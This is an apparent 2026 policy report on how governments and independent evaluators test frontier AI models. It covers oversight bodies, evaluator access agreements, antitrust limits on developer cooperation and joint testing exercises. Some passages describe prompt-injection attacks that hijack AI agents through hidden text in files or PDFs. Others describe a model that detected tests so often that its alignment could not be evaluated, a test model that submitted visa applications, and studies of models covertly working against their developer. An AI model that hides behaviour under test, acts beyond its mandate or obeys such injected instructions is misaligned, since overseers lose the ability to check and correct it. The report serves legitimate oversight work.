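The argument against involving more bodies is that each one takes time. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days with a model, according to Tom's Hardware, and the final order gives it no more than 30. If an outside assessor took ten of those days, the NSA would have 20. The Federation of American Scientists considers the added time manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The delay could be even shorter if a centre checked the benchmark once, before any model arrived,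 and then rescored only a sample of results.

### What happened before and after the August deadline

The government used its influence before the framework was in place. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by 18 July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. De Mooy writes that the process appeared to depend on government pressure, and that developers probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

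The strongest measure came from the Commerce Department, whose only role in section 3 is to be consulted through NIST. The department used export controls, which the order does not mention. De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models, while *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes a restriction on foreign access to one model. Whatever its exact reach, the measure shows how little clause (c) protects a developer from delay, because a department with no vote on the threshold could still block access to models under another law.

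Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House finished the framework by the deadline but would not disclose even who had seen it. An official told CBS News that companies would attend a meeting about it (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. His list of unanswered questions included which models the framework covered and who could read it.

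At least one developer, OpenAI, has used the process, submitting GPT-6 Astra for review before release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the review productive and said of the voluntary step, "But we of course did it," according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. His remark supports Ropes & Gray's prediction that voluntary reviews tend to become something companies feel they must do. One company's praise doesn't show that the review was thorough, and neither side has to publish the results or even confirm that a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

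The National Cyber Director's office has also reportedly taken on a decision that section 3 does not assign to it. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the American government test new models before the British institute does, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the British institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to certain American organisations. The institute did test Astra before its release.

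The Office of the National Cyber Director has more authority than its listed role suggests. Horizon reports that it led much of the order's drafting and that other agencies consult it at nearly every step, though it has only a few dozen staff. As one of the three builders of the benchmark, CISA formally outranks it in that work. But CISA has lost about a third of its staff in a year and is on its third acting director, so it probably has less influence in practice than either that office or the NSA, which has one of the government's strongest groups of cyber specialists.

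### What the Super Intelligence Force added

The creation of the Super Intelligence Force in October did not change section 3. No public document transfers the NSA Director's determination to the Force or gives NIST a larger role in making it. The Force's leaders have taken on matters that the June order did not cover.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor of the federal personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses NIST and its testing institute.

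*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the work is divided. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the September accord. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The president's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and control over models. The Force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

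The Super Intelligence Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, but did not discuss new laws or rules at their first official meeting. LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026) reports that the Force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities". So the warning depends on powers that the leaders or their colleagues already have. For example, Ferguson's commission can act against deceptive companies, and the Justice Department has set up its own task force, which is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

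The Force has also begun to interpret technical findings in public. CNA reported that at the December meeting with the accord's signatories, Force members repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The assessment may well be correct, but section 3 doesn't make anyone responsible for such statements or for showing the evidence behind them.

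A developer with a new model now deals with the NSA Director on the designation, Clayton and Cairncross on the accord, and Michael on incidents. If a test run gets into an outside computer, all of them have a reason to contact the developer. The Force is due to recommend a policy by February 2027 and could use it to settle who goes first.

### A model mandate for four developers

Suppose the Model Testing Desk gets a second chance, with more staff and a written mandate. Four developers have signed a voluntary agreement to give the Desk each new frontier model 30 days before release. The university group and the defence laboratory still run the tests. A national measurement institute and a cyber security agency also take part.

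| Decision | Who decides | Whom the decider must consult | Time to reply | Who receives written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models the scheme covers | The Desk, using a public screen | The model's developer and the cyber agency | 2 working days | Everyone consulted |
| Danger threshold | The measurement institute, once a year | All four developers, both evaluators, the Desk and the cyber agency | 20 working days | The public |
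| Test method | The evaluator running the test, before access begins | The Desk, the other evaluator and the developer, which advises on tools | 5 working days | The Desk |
| Access: version, safeguards and dates | The Desk, within the signed agreement | The developer and both evaluators | 2 working days | Everyone consulted |
| What the result means | The Desk | The developer, both evaluators and the cyber agency | 3 working days | Everyone consulted and the measurement institute |
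| Publication | The Desk | The developer, about trade secrets, and the cyber agency, about details that would help an attacker | 5 working days | The public |
| Release, delay or restriction | The developer | The Desk and the cyber agency | 2 working days | The Desk, and the public if the model is over the threshold |

Each row has one decider, so two offices cannot both claim a decision or both disown it. The measurement institute sets the threshold and the Desk applies it, which answers the main objection to the NSA Director's role without adding a step to each review. No decider needs another body's agreement. If a consulted body misses the deadline, the decider goes ahead and records that no reply came.

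Thirty days contain about 21 working days. The consultations on coverage, access, interpretation and release take up to nine of them (2 + 2 + 3 + 2), which leaves 12 for testing. The Desk can gain two more by consulting on coverage and access at the same time. If each consultation had a ten-day deadline and they ran one after another, the four would take 40 working days, and the model would be on sale before they ended.

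The duty to give reasons matters most when people disagree. Suppose the threshold is a 30% success rate on the practice network. The university group measures 22% and the defence laboratory 41%, because the laboratory's software was better. The developer argues that the lower figure is fairer, since few customers have such software. The Desk decides that the model is over the threshold and has to explain why in writing. It might write that a criminal could buy the same software for $500, which the developer can check and dispute. Written reasons also give the developer something specific to appeal against, though an appeal would need its own rules.

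The scheme is voluntary, so the developer can still release the model, but it would have to explain publicly why it did so despite the result. A country with a suitable law could assign the last row to a regulator and leave the rest of the table unchanged.

The table gives the Desk only formal authority over four of the seven decisions. If its staff can only read the evaluators' summaries, they will usually accept whatever the most confident expert tells them. The mandate should therefore also give the Desk the full test records and enough skilled people to repeat a sample of the runs before the three-day comment period ends.

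## Securing access to models without breaking confidentiality or competition law

Evaluators can judge only what developers let them see. Developers limit access to protect trade secrets, and a lead coordinator that works with several of them holds information that each one's rivals would like to have. Developers may also break competition law if they use the coordinator to share competitively sensitive information or agree on release dates.

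### What each level of access can support

| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries, safeguards on | What a customer can get from the model | Whether the model lacks an ability or is refusing to use it |
| Queries with reduced safeguards | What the model could do for someone who stole it or defeated its protections | Whether better tools or more training would bring out more |
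| Visible reasoning | Whether the model noticed the test or planned to break a rule | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Fine-tuning (further training by the evaluator) | Whether the model has abilities that prompting misses | How the model behaves in normal use |
| Training checkpoints (copies saved during training) and records | When a behaviour appeared and whether training rewarded it | How the company uses the finished model |
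| Internal documents and staff interviews | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Problems that nobody at the company has noticed |

If a model refuses all of an evaluator's ordinary queries, this shows only that its safeguards resist those queries. According to guidance from OpenAI, an evaluator who wants to claim that the safeguards would resist a determined attacker should use the strongest credible attack and report how much effort went into it.

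Brief access to a model may not be enough to evaluate its alignment. In January 2026 Apollo Research received an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a second version two days later. The model recognised tests so often that Apollo could not properly evaluate its alignment, according to a forum post by Ivanov that quotes Anthropic's account. A model's visible reasoning can reveal that it treats a situation as a possible test, but testers need more experiments to find out how it behaves when it does not.

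Testers also benefit from knowing how a product is built. In 2025 the American institute got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two security flaws that it first thought attackers couldn't use. After more analysis, the team combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

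Documents let an evaluator check a developer's reasoning as well as its model. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. For an earlier review, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see exactly what the public version left out (METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

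Time limits matter as much as the type of access. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, three outside researchers spent six days on site at OpenAI. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

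### The embedded-evaluator agreements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic is creating three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. Those in the highest tier, where Anthropic has placed METR, also get employee-like access.

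On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements.

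| Agreement | Scope | Reported duration | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Models, incidents and safety practices | No end date | Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's risk assessors | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Anthropic and SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | No end date | Limited, for a narrow review | SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval |
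| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with a team of six | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | No end date | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | No terms reported |
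| OpenAI and Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | No end date | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Goodfire will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

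Two accounts of the Anthropic agreement differ on whether METR is barred from seeing sensitive information or only from publishing it. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. A shorter version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, describes customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as grounds for redaction. The difference matters because METR could use architecture details in reaching a conclusion even if it could not publish them.

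The two companies also treat conversations with staff differently. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI approves in advance which staff Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

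Evaluators are more likely to miss a problem if they can interview only staff on an approved list. Suppose five of a developer's 200 researchers know about a serious flaw. An evaluator who interviews ten researchers at random has about a 23% chance of speaking to at least one of the five, while interviewing 50 raises the chance to about 77%. If the developer chooses the ten, the chance may be lower than 23%.

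Apollo also can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo would need the system's logs or OpenAI's confirmation to report it. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, so readers might learn only that it declined to confirm something.

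Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### What is missing when each developer negotiates alone

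None of OpenAI's four agreements covers whether the company follows its own safety practices, as thezvi points out, but METR's agreement with Anthropic does. METR could therefore report "no serious problems found" at both companies after examining Anthropic's practices and OpenAI's largest training run, and a reader who saw only the conclusions would think they meant the same thing.

Evaluators also have little bargaining power on their own. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI recently dismissed, recalled outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised them much more. In October, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. A developer can reject METR's proposal and find another evaluator, but it would find it harder to refuse terms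 that a lead had agreed with all the evaluators.

METR has shown that several developers will accept a common process. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for an assessment covering the same four weeks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control.

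A lead could turn this into a standard agreement with:

- the minimum access an evaluator needs before making each kind of claim;
- a short list of grounds for redaction and a deadline for requesting one;
- private interviews with staff whom the evaluator chooses;
- a statement in every report of what access the evaluator requested and received.

The last term would take almost no effort to meet. An evaluator could write, "We asked to fine-tune the model and interview 40 staff. The developer refused fine-tuning and allowed 12 interviews, so we cannot rule out hidden abilities." But common terms could also reduce access if the most open developer cut back to match them. The agreement should therefore set a minimum and let developers offer more.

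### Keeping rivals' secrets apart

A lead coordinator that arranges access for six developers could learn the release dates and weaknesses of all their models. The simplest protection is to give each developer its own team and stop those teams from sharing raw material. At two people per team, this would take 12 people, plus a small group to write joint reports from finished results. A waiting period before staff move to another developer's team or take a job with a rival would also help. These measures are less drastic than barring an organisation from working with two developers, which would have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

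Evaluators can work on the developer's premises and computers, as METR does at Anthropic, so that sensitive files never leave. If the lead needs its own copies, it should keep them in a secure facility and record who opens them, because attackers already target evaluators. METR reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave it access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

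Averaging the developers' results can still reveal individual scores if only a few developers take part. If the lead tells two developers that their models' average success rate on a hacking test was 30%, the one that scored 10% can work out that the other scored 50%. With six developers, it can work out only that the other five averaged 34%. American competition agencies once used a similar idea for surveys of prices and wages in healthcare. They generally did not challenge a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed to each figure, and no provider supplied more than a quarter of it. They withdrew this policy in 2023, but it is still a sensible starting point for averages.

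Some findings, such as a new way to defeat safeguards, are worth sharing quickly. The lead can describe the attack without naming the developer that discovered it. The lead should not reveal to developers when a rival plans to release a model, how much the rival is spending on training, or how its unreleased model scored.

Sending information through a third party does not make it lawful to share. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) describes two recent American appeals court cases about software that recommends prices to competing businesses. Both courts considered whether the software pooled the competitors' non-public information. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether hotel chains shared information through a common data provider. A lead coordinator would be a common data provider for AI developers, so it needs to control what it passes on.

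### How an American court would judge cooperation

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court would begin by looking for an agreement. A developer that decides alone to delay its model has not made one. The law firm Holland & Knight notes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that an embedded evaluator's contract with one developer does not require coordination with rivals. Several developers that sign up with the same lead coordinator come closer to an agreement with one another, especially if each joins on condition that the others do.

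The court would then look at what the competitors had agreed to do. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or restrict output that aren't part of a legitimate joint project, are illegal per se, meaning the companies can't defend them by showing good effects. Courts judge most other cooperation under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits to competition against its harm. Joint testing would normally fall under the rule of reason, but a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output.

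An agreement to restrict competition may be illegal even if its intentions are good. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangered the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. In 1969, the Justice Department accused car companies of using joint research on pollution controls to delay installing the devices, and the companies settled without a trial. These cases suggest that it would be fairly safe legally for developers to share a test of biological risks, but not to agree to hold back every model until summer.

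Using a safety standard to exclude a rival also carries antitrust risk. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won by four votes. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel conduit company antitrust immunity for its part in the vote. Developers would run a similar risk if they packed the committee that sets a capability threshold to keep a competitor off the market.

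A government official's encouragement does not necessarily protect developers from antitrust liability. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' claim that their price-fixing scheme was lawful because officials knew about it and approved. So developers can't assume that the White House accord would cover an agreement to delay releases. A law requiring the delay would protect them much better.

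Private plaintiffs can sue too, and can normally recover three times their losses. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a case filed in September 2026 that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown. The lawsuit doesn't prove they had an agreement, but it shows that reassurance from federal officials would not remove all the risk.

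### What American officials have offered

No American agency has issued formal guidance specifically on AI safety cooperation, but several officials have commented on it. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep cracking down on unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who was running the division by September, suggested existing law could accommodate safety cooperation and said any developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said that combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep competitors out.

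Woodward pointed to a 2014 cybersecurity policy in which the two agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise competition concerns. A warning about an attack on AI models fits that policy well, but release dates, training budgets and some test results do not. Rivals learn little from a score for a model already on sale, since they could mostly measure it themselves, but a score for an unreleased model shows them what they will soon have to compete with.

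According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that a panel of competition experts mostly opposed a special exemption for AI but thought guidance would help. One panellist warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that limited competition.

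Beyond guidance, AI companies have sought a broad exemption from competition law for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver. These positions are consistent if the talks do not include an agreement to slow down. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would allow companies to share information about cyber or biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to take their data.

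Developers can already use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement, the law also limits damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount, plus interest and possibly legal fees. Similar protection applies to organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies taking part in them. The Act does not cover exchanges of prices or marketing plans that the research doesn't need, and it would not make an agreement to delay products lawful.

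For more certainty, a lead can describe its plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In 2014 the department told the security company CyberPoint that it did not intend to challenge its platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. A letter covers only the conduct described. It does not prevent private lawsuits, and the department can change its mind. A lead should still request one before it starts collecting results, because changing the database's design at that stage is easier than defending it in court later.

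### The European rules

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice can be looser than an agreement, so developers might break the rules by exchanging sensitive plans. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, suggest limiting who sees such information, using an independent trustee, and combining figures so that nobody can identify individual companies.

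Under the guidelines, technical standards raise fewer concerns if anyone affected can take part in setting them, the process is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can use the standards on fair terms. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would need a closer legal review if it made its tests binding on members. Joint research by competitors can qualify for an automatic exemption if their combined market share is no more than 25%, but the largest AI developers may exceed that. They could still defend an agreement if its benefits reach consumers, its restrictions are necessary, and enough competition remains.

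In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum, though they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission didn't object to other parts of their cooperation, including a common filler neck for the cleaning fluid's tank. AI developers could likewise share a cyber range lawfully but break the law by agreeing how safe to make their models.

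### One lawful exchange and one risky one

Suppose one of the Model Testing Desk's four developers discovers that hidden text in a PDF can take control of its AI agent. The developer sends the Desk the attack and a way to block it. The Desk removes the developer's name and sends the warning to all four developers, and to any other company that asks. Each company tests its own models and decides on its own what to fix and when to release. This exchange is probably lawful in the United States and Europe, because the developers share only what they need to fix the flaw, and they continue to compete.

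Now suppose the Desk invites the four to a meeting about network attacks. One developer reveals that its unreleased model succeeds in 41% of runs and will go on sale on 3 March. The others give their own scores and dates. All four then agree to wait until June to release any model that scores above 30%, and to ask cloud companies not to sell computing power to a fifth developer that refuses to join. They have shared commercial plans, agreed to restrict output and tried to exclude a rival, and the presence of the Desk's staff wouldn't make this lawful.

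The Desk could get most of the safety information without the meeting. Each developer would tell only its own Desk team about its model and release date. The measurement institute would publish the 30% threshold, and the Desk would tell each developer privately whether its model had passed. Each developer would then decide about release on its own. If the government wanted every model above the threshold to wait until June, it would need a law requiring the delay.

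## Running the same tests across several developers and evaluators

When several evaluators test several developers' models, a gap between two scores can come from the models, the evaluators' set-ups or luck. The Model Testing Desk's university group measured 22% and its defence laboratory 41% on the same model, so that gap could not have come from the model. A lead has to plan a common test so that people can tell these causes apart.

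### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, which runs the test, presents the games through a harness, the software that shows the model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score in September 2026 was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

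The lower score came from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model. In it, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also kept Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long conversations using OpenAI's method. The two runs' different reasoning settings explain very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the lower-scoring run.

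OpenAI had complained about the Standard approach two months earlier. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to keep relearning the game. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

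OpenAI wants evaluators to use the settings that its customers use. It gains from higher scores, but its argument is sound for tests of dangerous abilities, because a criminal would use the best software available. ARC Prize argues for a common harness because it lets readers compare developers. It now publishes labeled scores from both setups, and a lead coordinator should do the same.

However, reports sometimes omit which harness produced a score. The Next Web acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score was 62.7%.

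### The government institutes' joint exercises

The international network of government institutes has published three joint testing exercises. The AI Security Institute lists ten members of the network, including Kenya and the European Union. Britain coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, so they chose models already public.

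| Exercise | Who led | Who ran the models | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October–November 2024 | United States, Britain and Singapore | The three leads | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in 14 languages |
| Languages, early 2025 | Singapore | Singapore, with repeat runs by Australia and Japan | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Five kinds of harm in ten languages |
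| Agents: fraud and data leaks, July 2025 | Singapore | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Two unnamed models as agents, two more as judges | 156 tasks in each of nine languages |
| Agents: cyberattacks, July 2025 | Britain | Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking tasks from two benchmarks |

According to NIST, technical staff in the pilot met every week and wrote down their choices of prompts and settings, such as temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The institutes were using the pilot as practice, and they knew that some of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

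The language exercise was much larger, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The summary (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) names Singapore, Japan and Britain as leads, but the full report credits only Singapore. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, using the same settings but slightly different software to run the models, to see whether the software affected the results.

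*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that native speakers judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. A third model also scored the answers, and its verdicts differed from the humans' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Its most common error, which Anthropic had cautioned against, was passing a harmful answer because the answer opened with a warning.

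Whether it was harmful for a model to comply with a prompt sometimes also depended on the country. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada, so complying there was harmless.

For the fraud and leaks tests of July 2025, the institutes gave AI agents simulated tools and three kinds of task. Some tasks were plainly criminal. Others were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. The rest were innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.

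Scoring was harder than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one judge model's scores differed from human scores on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other's on 23% to 41%. The judge models were usually too lenient, although both were stricter than humans in Mandarin. The human-scored totals also differ slightly within the report. The Canadian chapter gives the stronger model a pass rate of 57.1% in English and the French chapter gives it 60%, possibly because one team left out the tasks that nobody could score.

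In the cyberattack tests, the choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting. With the ordinary prompt, the better model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on the easier benchmark, Intercode, and 10.5% on the harder one, Cybench. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no clear overall effect. The three institutes began from the same settings and then divided the variations among themselves. They published results by model and setting, so readers cannot tell how much the results of the same test would have differed if another institute had run it.

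Another limit is that the institutes did not all do the same kind of work. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, reviewed the records of all three exercises and found that the lead institutes always ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and scored answers in Kiswahili, but no document shows it running a model. Canada, a much richer country, had a similar role. An institute that only receives transcripts can correct the scoring, but it can't tell whether a different set-up would have produced different transcripts. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part.

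No later exercise by the whole network was found as of November 2026. In the most recent joint round, which was smaller, the Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) and its South Korean counterpart tested whether agents expose sensitive data during routine work, a problem the two had noticed in the 2025 exercise.

### How MLCommons writes and hides its questions

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that produces shared benchmarks, includes the developers. Its safety test, AILuminate, covers 12 kinds of hazard. The working group that wrote it included experts from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as academics and civil society representatives, according to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*. Some of these companies therefore helped write a test for their own models.

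MLCommons (2026) specifies who may write new questions (its staff, volunteers from member organisations, approved members of the public and hired specialists) but not who votes if the members disagree. If six developers and four other organisations had one vote each, the developers could drop a whole category of questions by simple majority. A lead coordinator that adopts this model should publish its voting rule and ensure that developers don't hold a majority in votes on which questions to keep.

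The arrangements for secrecy are better documented. AILuminate has 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*. If a model does much better on the practice prompts than on the private ones, its developer has probably trained it for the test. MLCommons runs the official test and keeps prompts in reserve. During 2026 it has been building a system that will retire prompts once they stop separating safer models from less safe ones, and record who wrote each prompt, when and why. That record will be useful if a developer's volunteer writes prompts that are later used to test that developer's model.

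MLCommons has agreements with developers so that their abuse filters do not block thousands of alarming questions, but these private prompts still pass through the developer's computers. Google DeepMind is trying to avoid this with MLCommons, Singapore's institute and others, according to Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*. The partners run a small Gemini model on protected hardware that hides the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

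By contrast, the government network put the prompts from its language exercise in a public repository. That was reasonable for a study of methods, but a developer could train on those prompts before the next round.

### Preparing a common test

Suppose the Model Testing Desk wants its two evaluators to compare network attacks by two developers' models. The evaluators first agree on the claim to test. They need something more specific than "Model A is more dangerous," such as "With its developer's own harness and a million tokens per attempt, Model A reaches the database more often than Model B" (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This wording settles the ARC Prize problem and determines the access they need.

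They then freeze the tasks, so that everyone gets the same numbered version of the practice network, answer key and scoring rules, and nobody edits a copy. This is also the time to debate unclear cases. In the 2025 agent exercise, annotators disagreed over whether an agent could safely send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. The Singapore AI Safety Institute had already concluded from the language exercise that evaluators need standard criteria before they see any answers.

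The next things to settle are elicitation and the budget: the harness, tools, prompt, temperature, number of attempts and token limit. Giving every model identical settings is simplest, but it can favour one of them. When the institutes raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, one model's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while the other's barely changed. (The report's closing recommendations swap the two models, apparently by mistake.) It is fairer to give each model the same tuning budget and let the evaluator find the settings that suit it.

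Token limits also need checking. Doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes on Cybench for the model that was sensitive to temperature, even though it had run out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Seah and colleagues recommend setting the limit beyond the point where more tokens stop helping. They warn that this point may differ for more capable models, so a limit from 2025 would be a poor guide for Astra.

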